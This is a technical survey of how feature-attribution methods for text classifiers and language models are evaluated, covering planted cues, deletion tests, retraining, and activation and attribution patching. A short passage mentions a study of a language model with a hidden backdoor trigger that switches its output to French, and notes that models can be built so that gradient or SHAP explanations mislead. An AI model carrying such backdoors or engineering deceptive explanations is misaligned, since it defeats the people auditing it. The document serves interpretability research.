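The table shows average precision over the three datasets. Precision is the share of the cue's one or two tokens that a method places at the top of its ranking. LIME is included for comparison, and the LSTM is a BiLSTM.

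| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| IG, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
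| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No method was best on both architectures. Gradient-times-input always found the single token in the LSTM but missed it more often than not in BERT. The L2 norm of the gradient was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one token of a two-token cue. A good result on a single token didn't guarantee a good result on two. On the long IMDb reviews, gradient-times-input scored 1.00 for the single token but 0.35 for a token in context, with the same LSTM architecture.

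Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple cues in BERT. They trained each model once and didn't test SmoothGrad, SHAP or rollout.

### Norm, mean or dot product

On BERT, the norm and the mean use the same gradients, yet one finds nearly every cue and the other fewer than half. Layer normalisation accounts for this. BERT normalises each token's vector before the first layer, and normalisation begins by subtracting the mean of the coordinates. Adding the same number c to every coordinate therefore changes nothing in the output. Differentiating with respect to c gives

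Σⱼ ∂F/∂xⱼ = 0

The mean of the gradient is zero for every word, however much the word matters, so the values a program returns are rounding error. That error is probably larger for words with large gradients and has an arbitrary sign, so a decisive cue would land at the top of the ranking about half the time and at the bottom otherwise. This fits a precision of 0.41 and the results on Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments, where a single-token cue that the norm ranked first was, on average, 48 places down the mean's ranking. Bastings and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues that found only 12% to 13% of single-token cues in BERT, and they attribute the low figure to its use of the mean.

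Normalisation may also explain the dot product's poor results. IG with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient-times-input in all nine BERT tests, with either 100 or 1,000 points and for both logits and probabilities. This would be expected if the researchers scaled the whole vector that BERT normalises. Normalisation would undo the scaling, so the extra points would add nothing and gradient-times-input scores would be close to zero for every word. The mask baseline, which avoids this problem, raised precision.

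If this explanation is right, the gradient-times-input figures for BERT are weak evidence about transformers that normalise only the copy of a vector that enters each layer. The figures also show that researchers who report a result for "the gradient" need to say how they combined the coordinates.

### Altered labels

Planting a cue doesn't force a model to use it if the rest of the input is informative. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier benchmark in which the background of a photograph revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird. A model could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so the benchmark's assumption that a correct attribution map must highlight the background was wrong.

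To avoid this, they first reassign the labels. With two classes, each example keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label, so a model that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. They then alter each input according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to all images in one class. With r = 0.5, a model that classifies nearly all test images correctly must be using the alteration.

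The correct region can be larger than the visible cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top, so a faithful map may highlight an area where a person sees no watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area that the alteration could have affected as part of the correct region.

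Researchers trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with alterations such as watermarks, blurring and changes in brightness. About 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct explanation of those classifiers should place nearly all the attribution inside the altered regions. SHAP did best, placing 69% there on average, but a random map would place 40% there because the regions covered 40% of the image. Gradients and SmoothGrad did worse. The researchers also applied the procedure to text classifiers with attention and found deficiencies in attention weights as explanations. They recommend that anyone proposing a new method test it on altered data before others rely on it.

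### Joining texts of known class

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins two or four ordinary texts into a "mosaic" instead of adding an artificial token. Half of the texts come from a target class, such as positive reviews, and the test uses only texts that the model classifies correctly on their own. Words should get positive scores for the target class if they come from its texts and negative scores if they come from the others.

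The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that has the expected sign, after averaging over the length of each text. Suppose the positive and negative attributions average 0.3 and −0.1 in a positive review, and 0.1 and −0.3 in a negative review. If the target is "positive", the score is (0.3 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method, on DistilBERT | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion in tweets |
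|---|---|---|---|
| IG, unknown-word baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated gradients (IG) was the best method overall, although LIME did slightly better on IMDb. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues randomised the SST-2 model's weights, and IG's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

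The low scores of the other methods are harder to interpret. The plain gradient in this study is the mean over coordinates, which has to be zero in DistilBERT for the same reason as in BERT. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input, with added noise. Neely and colleagues found that a method of this kind agreed almost perfectly with IG on a recurrent network, so its chance-level score here, next to IG's 0.9, suggests a problem with the settings, such as the baseline or the amount of noise. The score isn't evidence about Shapley values computed from the model's outputs.

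The L2 norm, which scored highest in the planted-cue test on BERT, could not do well here either. It is never negative, so if a model relies equally on both kinds of text, the norm scores about 0.5 however well it identifies the important words.

TextFocus also works at the level of whole texts, not words. A method that gave all its positive scores to the full stops in the target texts would get a perfect result. A method that correctly gives "dull" a negative score in "never a dull moment" loses points if the review is positive. The researchers acknowledge that a text can contain evidence for another class, such as when a favourable review criticises the acting.

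### From a planted word to ordinary text

Planted cues are unusually easy to find. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, they consist of one or two tokens that never occur in normal text and fully determine the label. A model may classify an ordinary review by adding up dozens of weak signals that each depend on the surrounding words. A method that ranks the planted token first may not rank those signals correctly, and nobody knows the correct ranking. In many cases, precision fell even when the cue grew from one token to two.

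Some real shortcuts fall between these extremes. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT models trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". This cue depends on several tokens in the right order, because "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review. Tests with planted cues are good evidence of how well a method identifies shortcuts like this, but weaker evidence of how well it explains a judgement that draws on a whole paragraph.

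A method that clearly fails on a cue the model certainly uses is probably unreliable on ordinary text too, since ordinary text is unlikely to be easier. A method that succeeds on honestly trained models can still fail when the developer is dishonest. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) explains that models can be built so that gradient or SHAP scores mislead.

### Language models with a known mechanism

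*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a language model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the prompt that makes it continue in French. The study uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split the model's internal activations into separate features. It scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the logits for the first French tokens. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce French, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

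These scores are for internal features, not words, but an attribution over the whole context could make a similar mistake by crediting the French words already written instead of the trigger, as in Nguyen's translation example.

Researchers can also build a transformer whose algorithm is known from the start. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out, and Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights (*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2024). Because the program is known, researchers can check whether an explanation of the compiled model is correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 such programs and another of 86, whose models are supposed to resemble trained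 ones more closely.

Compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that matter for attribution. *Tracr* (2023) lists as limitations that each variable has its own separate directions in the model's vectors and that results may not generalise to real models. Compiled models also use hard attention, which selects positions instead of spreading weight over them. A small change to an embedding usually doesn't change which positions are selected, so the gradient can miss a word whose only role is to direct attention. A gradient method could therefore fail on a compiled model and still work on a trained one.

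*Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pre-trained language model to reproduce a compiled algorithm layer by layer. The resulting model contains a known algorithm but has also learned from ordinary text.

Even full knowledge of the algorithm doesn't determine the correct scores. We know everything the classifier g − 2ng computes, yet the methods disagree about "good" in "not good". We can use a known algorithm to identify a method that wrongly credits a word the program never reads, but not to choose between methods that divide the credit differently.

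## Tests that delete words from the input

A planted cue gives researchers a correct answer to check attribution scores against, but only for texts they have altered. On ordinary text, they usually test the scores by deleting the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the output changes. The comparisons of ordinary IG with Discretized and Sequential IG used such tests. Deletion tests work with any model and dataset and need no human judgements. But the results depend on how researchers remove the words, and in recent tests on decoders this choice has sometimes reversed the ranking of the methods.

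### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, define two measures. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, and let r be the words that a method ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without r)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(r alone)

A good choice of words has high comprehensiveness, because the model becomes less confident without them. It has low sufficiency, because the words alone nearly restore the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that "a dull and tedious film" is a negative review, and responds to shorter versions as follows:

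| Words in r | p without r | p with r alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "film" | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| "dull", "tedious" | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

"Dull" alone scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "tedious" is enough to produce the same prediction when "dull" is deleted. A method can therefore look good or bad depending on which measure the researcher reports and how many words r contains.

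Both measures test the removal reading of a score, but for a set of words instead of a single word. They don't test whether the scores divide the output correctly, because only the ranking determines r, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same result as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. The measures also don't show which words the model used, since "dull" has a comprehensiveness of only 0.02 even if the classifier used both adjectives.

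### Unfamiliar texts

The main objection to these tests is that deleting words makes the input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model saw in training. The output may change because the text is strange, regardless of which words are missing. For example, deleting "was" and "the" from a review can make it ungrammatical and lower the model's confidence. A method that ranks such words highly could then score well on comprehensiveness even if they mattered little to the original prediction.

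Deletion tests can also overrate an explanation, because models can be confident about fragments that mean nothing to people. Feng and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The few words left often made no sense to people as a basis for the prediction, yet the models remained confident. In one example, a question about what Tesla spent an investor's money on shrank to the single word "did", and the model still gave the same answer. As an explanation, "did" would score very well on the sufficiency measure. The word may be enough to trigger that answer, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it when given the whole question.

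DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they offer their measures as a starting point. Later researchers have tried to separate the effect of deleting particular words from the effect of damaging the text.

### Retraining and masked training

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for image classifiers. They remove the highest-ranked pixels from all training and test images, train a new network on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy means that those pixels carried information. By this test, many popular methods were no better than a random ranking. The exceptions combined gradients from many noisy copies of each image in particular ways, such as averaging the squared gradients.

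Retraining answers the objection but changes what the test measures. ROAR measures how much information about the label the remaining input contains, which is a property of the dataset, whereas an attribution score is meant to describe the original model. Suppose that every negative review contains both "dull" and "tedious", but the original classifier uses only "dull". A faithful method ranks "dull" first. After ROAR removes "dull", the new classifier learns to use "tedious" and is just as accurate, so the faithful method fails the test.

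Madsen and colleagues (2022) reduce this problem with a recursive version for text. They remove a few words, retrain the model, compute new scores, and use those scores to choose the next words to remove. In the example, the second round would remove "tedious" and accuracy would then fall. They tested LSTMs with attention and RoBERTa on eight datasets and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. However, the scores in later rounds describe the retrained models, so the final result is no longer about the first model.

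The gaps can also reveal the label. If a method tends to remove the beginning of negative reviews and the end of positive ones, the new model can learn to classify reviews by where the gaps are. Jacovi and Goldberg's classifier similarly recovered decisions from the positions of highlighted words. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing five methods at nine levels of removal requires training 45 new models, or 225 if each is trained with five random seeds.

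Madsen and colleagues (2024) randomly mask words in some of the training texts during fine-tuning, so that masked text is no longer unusual for the model. Researchers can then mask the highest-ranked words and test the same model that produced the prediction. This test still addresses the original question, but only for models trained this way. A favourable result doesn't carry over to a deployed chatbot that was never trained on texts with gaps. A related method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes an existing model on altered inputs, and therefore tests the adapted model rather than the original.

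### Random rankings as a control

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and compares a method's words with random words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top 20% of the tokens and measure how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [s(kept words) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

Here, s is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model is 78% sure that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. It is 72% sure with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% sure with an empty text, so the two words retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. They then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats. This test corresponds to sufficiency because it keeps the highest-ranked words instead of deleting them.

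Comparing a method with random deletion controls for the damage that all shortened texts share, but not for damage that depends on which words are missing. For example, a method that keeps neighbouring words may leave a readable phrase, while random selection usually leaves scattered words.

Basu and Chakraborty therefore also removed words in a second way, by replacing them with passages from other texts in the dataset after filtering out words that indicate a label. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 texts per task. On these models, they tested only gradients and the average attention over all layers and heads, which is simpler than rollout. The table shows win rates in per cent for attention on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and on the longer IMDb reviews.

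| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, replacement | IMDb, deletion | IMDb, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 66.6 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4 | 42.6 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 74.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3 | 77.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.1 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.7 | 65.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

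On e-SNLI, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 is the highest of the seven models when words are deleted and the lowest when they are replaced, a gap of 44 points. The win rate for gradients in the same model barely changes, from 83.7% under deletion to 83.4% under replacement. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients for this model when words are deleted, but far worse when they are replaced.

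A gap of 44 points is an outlier, however. Across the 21 combinations of a model and a short-text task, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of these combinations. On IMDb, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting four fifths of the words in a long review damages it more than replacing them does.

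Masking words caused larger problems. On sentences from film reviews, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8% under deletion, and gradients had 52.8%. Replacing the words with a token for unknown words, instead of deleting them, lowered the win rates to 12.9% and 22.0%. GPT-2 never learned what such a token means, so these results show how badly a test can fail on unfamiliar input.

In deletion tests, attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and English task. Basu and Chakraborty recommend gradients for explaining how models classify news by topic, but attention did better on that task in these tests for six of the seven models.

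Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of the 56 English results under deletion were "anti-faithful", meaning a win rate below 50%, and 14 of these were for gradients. In several film reviews, the gradient ranked the opening word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous". But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. The confidence intervals for individual results extend up to about five percentage points either side, so many of these nine may not differ from chance.

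In very short texts, 50% is too high a standard because the formula counts ties as losses. When one token is kept from a text of five, a random draw picks the same token as the method a fifth of the time. A perfect ranking can then win at most 80% of comparisons, and an arbitrary one wins 40% on average. The evidence for worse-than-random scores is strong for a few of the 18 combinations, such as gradients in GPT-2 on e-SNLI at 29.5%, but weak for about half.

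Other settings also change the results. For GPT-2 on German texts, gradients score higher than attention (54.5% to 47.2%) when the test keeps 10% of the tokens, but lower (42.0% to 66.6%) when it keeps 50%. Attention's win rate on English film reviews ranges from 43.4% to 72.7% depending on how the prompt is worded. For GPT-2 on French texts, attention's win rate with 20% of the tokens kept is 15.8% in the main results but about 49% in the test of different cut-offs. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

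Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients (IG) out of the tests on models with seven billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory, but they did test it on BERT. On short film reviews, the words selected with IG retained more of the prediction (0.492) than those selected with attention (0.398) or gradients (0.394). On IMDb, IG's words retained the least (0.149, compared with 0.385 for attention and 0.519 for gradients).

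### Keeping the same number of words

Soft-NS replaces the fixed cut-off with chance, keeping each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score s and setting it to zero otherwise. Its counterpart, Soft-NC, keeps a word with probability 1 − s. Let H be the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities for the original and the altered text, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Let H₀ be this distance when all embeddings are zero. Then

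Soft-NC = H(high-scoring words mostly removed) / H₀

Soft-NS = [H₀ − H(high-scoring words mostly kept)] / H₀, or 0 if this is negative

Higher values are better for both measures. The bias Huang and Chan found in them was large enough to rank random scores above real methods. On IMDb with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 tokens and got 0.089, gradient-times-input kept 19 and got 0.086, and last-layer attention kept 17 and got 0.052.

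Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and another gives them the square roots of those scores, about 0.89, 0.45, 0.45 and 0. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second about 1.8. With π = 0.3, the correction leaves the first method's scores unchanged and squares the second's, so both methods get the same result.

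Huang and Chan varied π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under the resulting curve. The table shows averages over five datasets, three for classification and two for text generation.

| Model and corrected measure | Last-layer attention | Gradient-times-input | IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Soft-NS | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Mistral 7B, Soft-NS | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.458 | 0.365 |
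| Llama 3.1 70B, Soft-NS | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Soft-NC | 0.768 | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B, Soft-NC | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Soft-NC | 0.416 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.377 |

After the correction, all three methods clearly beat random scores on Soft-NS, but their order changes with the model. On Soft-NC, IG is no better than random for Mistral and slightly worse for the largest Llama. Attention also does worse than random scores on the smaller Llama, but only because of BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where the values are around 2 instead of below 1. Without BoolQ, attention scores highest (0.567), followed by gradient-times-input (0.549), IG (0.542) and random scores (0.502).

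Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average Soft-NC on all three models. For each dataset and model, they tuned the number of layers it combines on the same measures they then reported, which gives it an advantage over methods without such tuning. IG may have been at a disadvantage because they used only 16 points along its path, while Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 for an accurate total.

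Huang and Chan acknowledge that the rescaled measures don't solve the problem of unfamiliar input, because a text with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike real text. Setting an embedding to zero also changes the attention weights in the rest of the model. In a second version of the test, they hold those weights at their values for the original text, so the measured effect comes mainly from the missing content. Gradient-times-input then does better than attention on both measures in both smaller models, but never by more than 0.013.

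They also ran an ordinary deletion test on the classification tasks, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted class changed. On average, attention did better than gradient-times-input and IG in both smaller models, but gradient-times-input did best of the three on BoolQ, and IG did worse than random on IMDb. The three ways of removing words therefore give different rankings of these methods, even with the same texts and models.

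### Prompts with one decisive example

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) avoid deleting words by building prompts in which they know which part should matter. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. In one of their tasks, the examples "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters". A single example, "vvv → vvvvv", rules out doubling, so the model should complete "i →" with "iii". An attribution method succeeds if it gives the "vvv" example the highest total score.

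The experiments used six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on each task, and kept only correct answers. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing succeeds 10% of the time. Leave-one-out, applied to whole examples, generally did best. Among the gradient-based methods, the L1 norm of the gradient usually did better than gradient-times-input, and IG did worst on all six tasks. Attention weights generally did poorly. The gradient-based methods tended to do worse in larger models, but their performance stayed about the same or improved when the prompt contained 50 or 100 examples.

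Ye and colleagues point out that the tasks favour leave-one-out, because nobody can solve them reliably without the decisive example. But with Gemma 2 2B, leave-one-out found that example only 50% to 56% of the time on four of the five ambiguous tasks. The researchers found out why by checking the model's answers with the example removed. In a task where the rule is either "copy the letter in a certain position" or "copy the letter that differs from the rest", the model answered as if the first rule applied. It got 98% of the questions right when that rule was correct and 0.5% when it was not.

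Each rule was correct for half of the questions, so in about half of them removing the decisive example made no difference to the answer. A method that finds the example when removing it changes the answer, and guesses otherwise, would succeed 55% of the time, close to the 56% that leave-one-out achieved. If a score is meant to measure the effect of removing an example, a low score is correct when the model would have given the same answer without the example. The benchmark counts that low score as an error because the researchers assumed the model must have used the example.

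IG's poor result has several possible causes. Ye and colleagues used the other three methods, but not IG, to explain the difference between the correct answer and the alternative, although Yin and Neubig had shown that this choice of target matters. Their zero baseline for IG did better than padding tokens, but layer normalisation can make such scores inaccurate unless the calculation uses many points. Ye and colleagues suspect that a prompt halfway between zero and the real examples no longer describes the same task.

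Datta, Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that IG reliably captures how much individual examples influence the prediction, and that later examples generally score higher, both with IG and with methods that use no gradients. The two results can both be true. If later examples influence a model more, a method that measures this correctly could still fail to rank an early decisive example first. Ye and colleagues also found that position matters. In their simplest task, where the model looks up a value given earlier in the prompt, IG did better when the relevant example came near the end. Datta and colleagues also find that IG works better with some prompt formats than others, so neither result supports a general verdict on IG for in-context learning.

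### Influence through the generated answer

To include the indirect influence that a prompt has on the final answer through earlier generated sentences, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes a method called CAGE. It applies an attribution method to every generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and the sentences generated so far. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scores, the total influence is

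A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ through two, and so on. Suppose a model's first generated sentence gets 0.9 from prompt sentence 1 and 0.1 from prompt sentence 2, and its answer gets 0.1 and 0.3 from them directly and 0.6 from the first generated sentence. The usual approach ignores the last number and ranks sentence 2 first. CAGE gives sentence 1 a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and sentence 2 a score of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

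Like rollout, this calculation cannot show when part of the input counted against the answer. IG's scores of −1 and 0 for "not good" would both be zero, leaving nothing to divide. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the totals unstable, because they change sign and grow as they pass from one sentence to the next.

The CAGE experiments tested only one of the five methods, IG, both alone and multiplied by attention weights. They compared it with three methods that alter the prompt and measure the effect, using Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The deletion test replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the answer's probability, where a smaller area is better. CAGE improved the average result for every method on every model and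 dataset in the main tests. For IG on maths problems, the area fell from 0.257 to 0.229 with the smaller Llama and from 0.204 to 0.196 with the larger Qwen.

Including indirect influence can also change which method scores best. On maths problems with the smaller Llama, IG scored better than simply removing sentences when indirect influence was left out (0.257 against 0.289, where lower is better). With CAGE, which includes it, removing sentences scored better (0.213 against 0.229).

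### An advantage for methods that delete

As with Sequential IG and the masking tests, a deletion test favors methods that calculate their scores by deleting words. Leave-one-out gives its highest score to the word whose removal lowers the output most. If the test removes words in the same way, no other method can choose a single word with higher comprehensiveness.

The guarantee no longer holds when the test removes several words. In "a dull and tedious film", "film" has a leave-one-out score of 0.03 and each adjective has 0.02. Deleting the two words with the highest scores would therefore remove "film" and one adjective, although removing both adjectives has a much larger effect. Huang and Chan write that value zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, should in theory be the upper bound in deletion tests that measure changes in probability. This example shows why that isn't generally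 true when several tokens are removed. In their test, which counts changes of class, value zeroing ranked first on Llama 3.1 8B but below attention on Mistral.

Walker and Ewetz's results show how much the type of test can matter. One of their comparison methods, context length probing, replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as their deletion test does. The table compares context length probing with IG on maths problems, both without CAGE. Coverage measures how evenly a method spreads its scores over the sentences needed to solve the problem, in prompts that also contain irrelevant sentences, and higher is better.

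| Model | Deletion, IG | Deletion, probing | Coverage, IG | Coverage, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.257 | 0.233 | 0.551 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.238 | 0.160 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.310 | 0.224 | 0.382 | 0.368 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | 0.161 | 0.582 | 0.423 |

Probing does best on the deletion test for all four models, but integrated gradients has better coverage on three. Coverage isn't neutral either, because using it means assuming that the model relied about equally on every sentence a person would need. Still, because the two measures disagree on three models, the deletion results alone can't establish that probing describes these models better.

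Madsen and colleagues found that training a model on masked texts made methods that use masking consistently more faithful by their masking test. Part of this improvement is real, because such a model handles masked texts sensibly when these methods compute their scores. But the test may still favor these methods because it also masks words. SHAP also scores words by removing them and might benefit in the same way, but none of the studies of decoders above tested SHAP, SmoothGrad or attention rollout.

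## Attribution scores checked against interventions inside the model

The formulas for scoring words can also score internal parts of a model, such as attention heads and single neurons in feed-forward networks, because one can multiply their activations by gradients, just as with embeddings. Researchers can check these scores by replacing an activation, running the rest of the model and measuring the effect on the output. They usually take the replacement from a run on another real text, so the component gets a value that it takes on some real input, which isn't guaranteed when a word embedding is set to zero.

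### Activation patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a simple pair of texts. The model continues "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the reference text has "Beijing" in place of "Barcelona". Activation patching measures the effect of one component in three steps:

1. Run the model on the reference text and store the component's activation a′.
2. Run the model on the original text, but replace the component's own activation a with a′.
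3. Subtract the target's original value from its new value.

If M(a) is the target as a function of this one activation, the effect is M(a′) − M(a).

The reference text is the baseline and determines what the experiment measures. Both texts name a city and ask for its country, so a component that responds only to this format should have nearly the same activation in both, and an effect close to zero. A component that identifies the city can have a large effect. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting an activation from the Barcelona text into the Beijing run to test whether it is enough to restore "Spain", much as sufficiency tests do for words.

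Intervening on each component takes a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The measured effect can be used to check a score only if the score is read as an estimate of what removing the component would do. If two attention heads supply the same information, patching either one alone may change nothing, as with "dull" and "tedious". Later components can also compensate for a patched one, reducing its measured effect. A component with no measured effect may therefore still have taken part in the computation.

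### Attribution patching

For a small change in the activation, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Attribution patching uses the right-hand side as an estimate of the effect. It scores every component with two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call the formula "essentially identical" to gradient-times-input with a baseline, which is (a − a′) · ∇M(a). Only the sign differs, because attribution patching estimates the change from replacing a with a′. If a′ is zero, attribution patching gives ordinary gradient-times-input with its sign reversed.

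Attribution patching's estimate can be far too small when attention is saturated. An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Suppose a head reads two positions with scores of 6 and 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.998. If patching the first position's key lowers its score to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the weight, like the function that levels off, is nearly flat at the starting score. Its slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.015.

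Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all keys and queries together, the correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

Gradient estimates can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To address this, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which computes one estimate per layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values of these estimates, with a small correction for the number of layers. In this example, GradDrop gives about 0.11 if the model has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Its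 estimate would not always be this close to the true effect, but it makes the component harder to overlook.

They report that three neurons whose ranks improved most had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios fit this explanation. The neuron with no direct effect must have had a different problem, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled each other out.

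Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components. AtP\*, the version with both corrections, did better still at finding components that the original method missed. These tests compared rankings, so they don't show whether the estimated effect sizes were right. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the scores to shortlist components and then patching each one. This identifies overrated components but not overlooked ones, so they also patch random subsets of the rest to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

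### Larger components and larger errors

Attribution patching may work worse for whole layers than for single neurons, because replacing a layer's output is a bigger change. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case from GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching's estimates for the outputs of feed-forward networks had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The RelP method replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for sending an output score back through a network. It raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same number of passes through the model.

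This matters for word scores because a word's embedding is a large component too. Patching the embedding at one position amounts to replacing the word, and the change can affect every later layer. Good results for single neurons are therefore weak evidence that gradient-times-input predicts the effect of editing a prompt.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

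½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a

and H is the matrix of the target's second derivatives with respect to the activation. For neurons, this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

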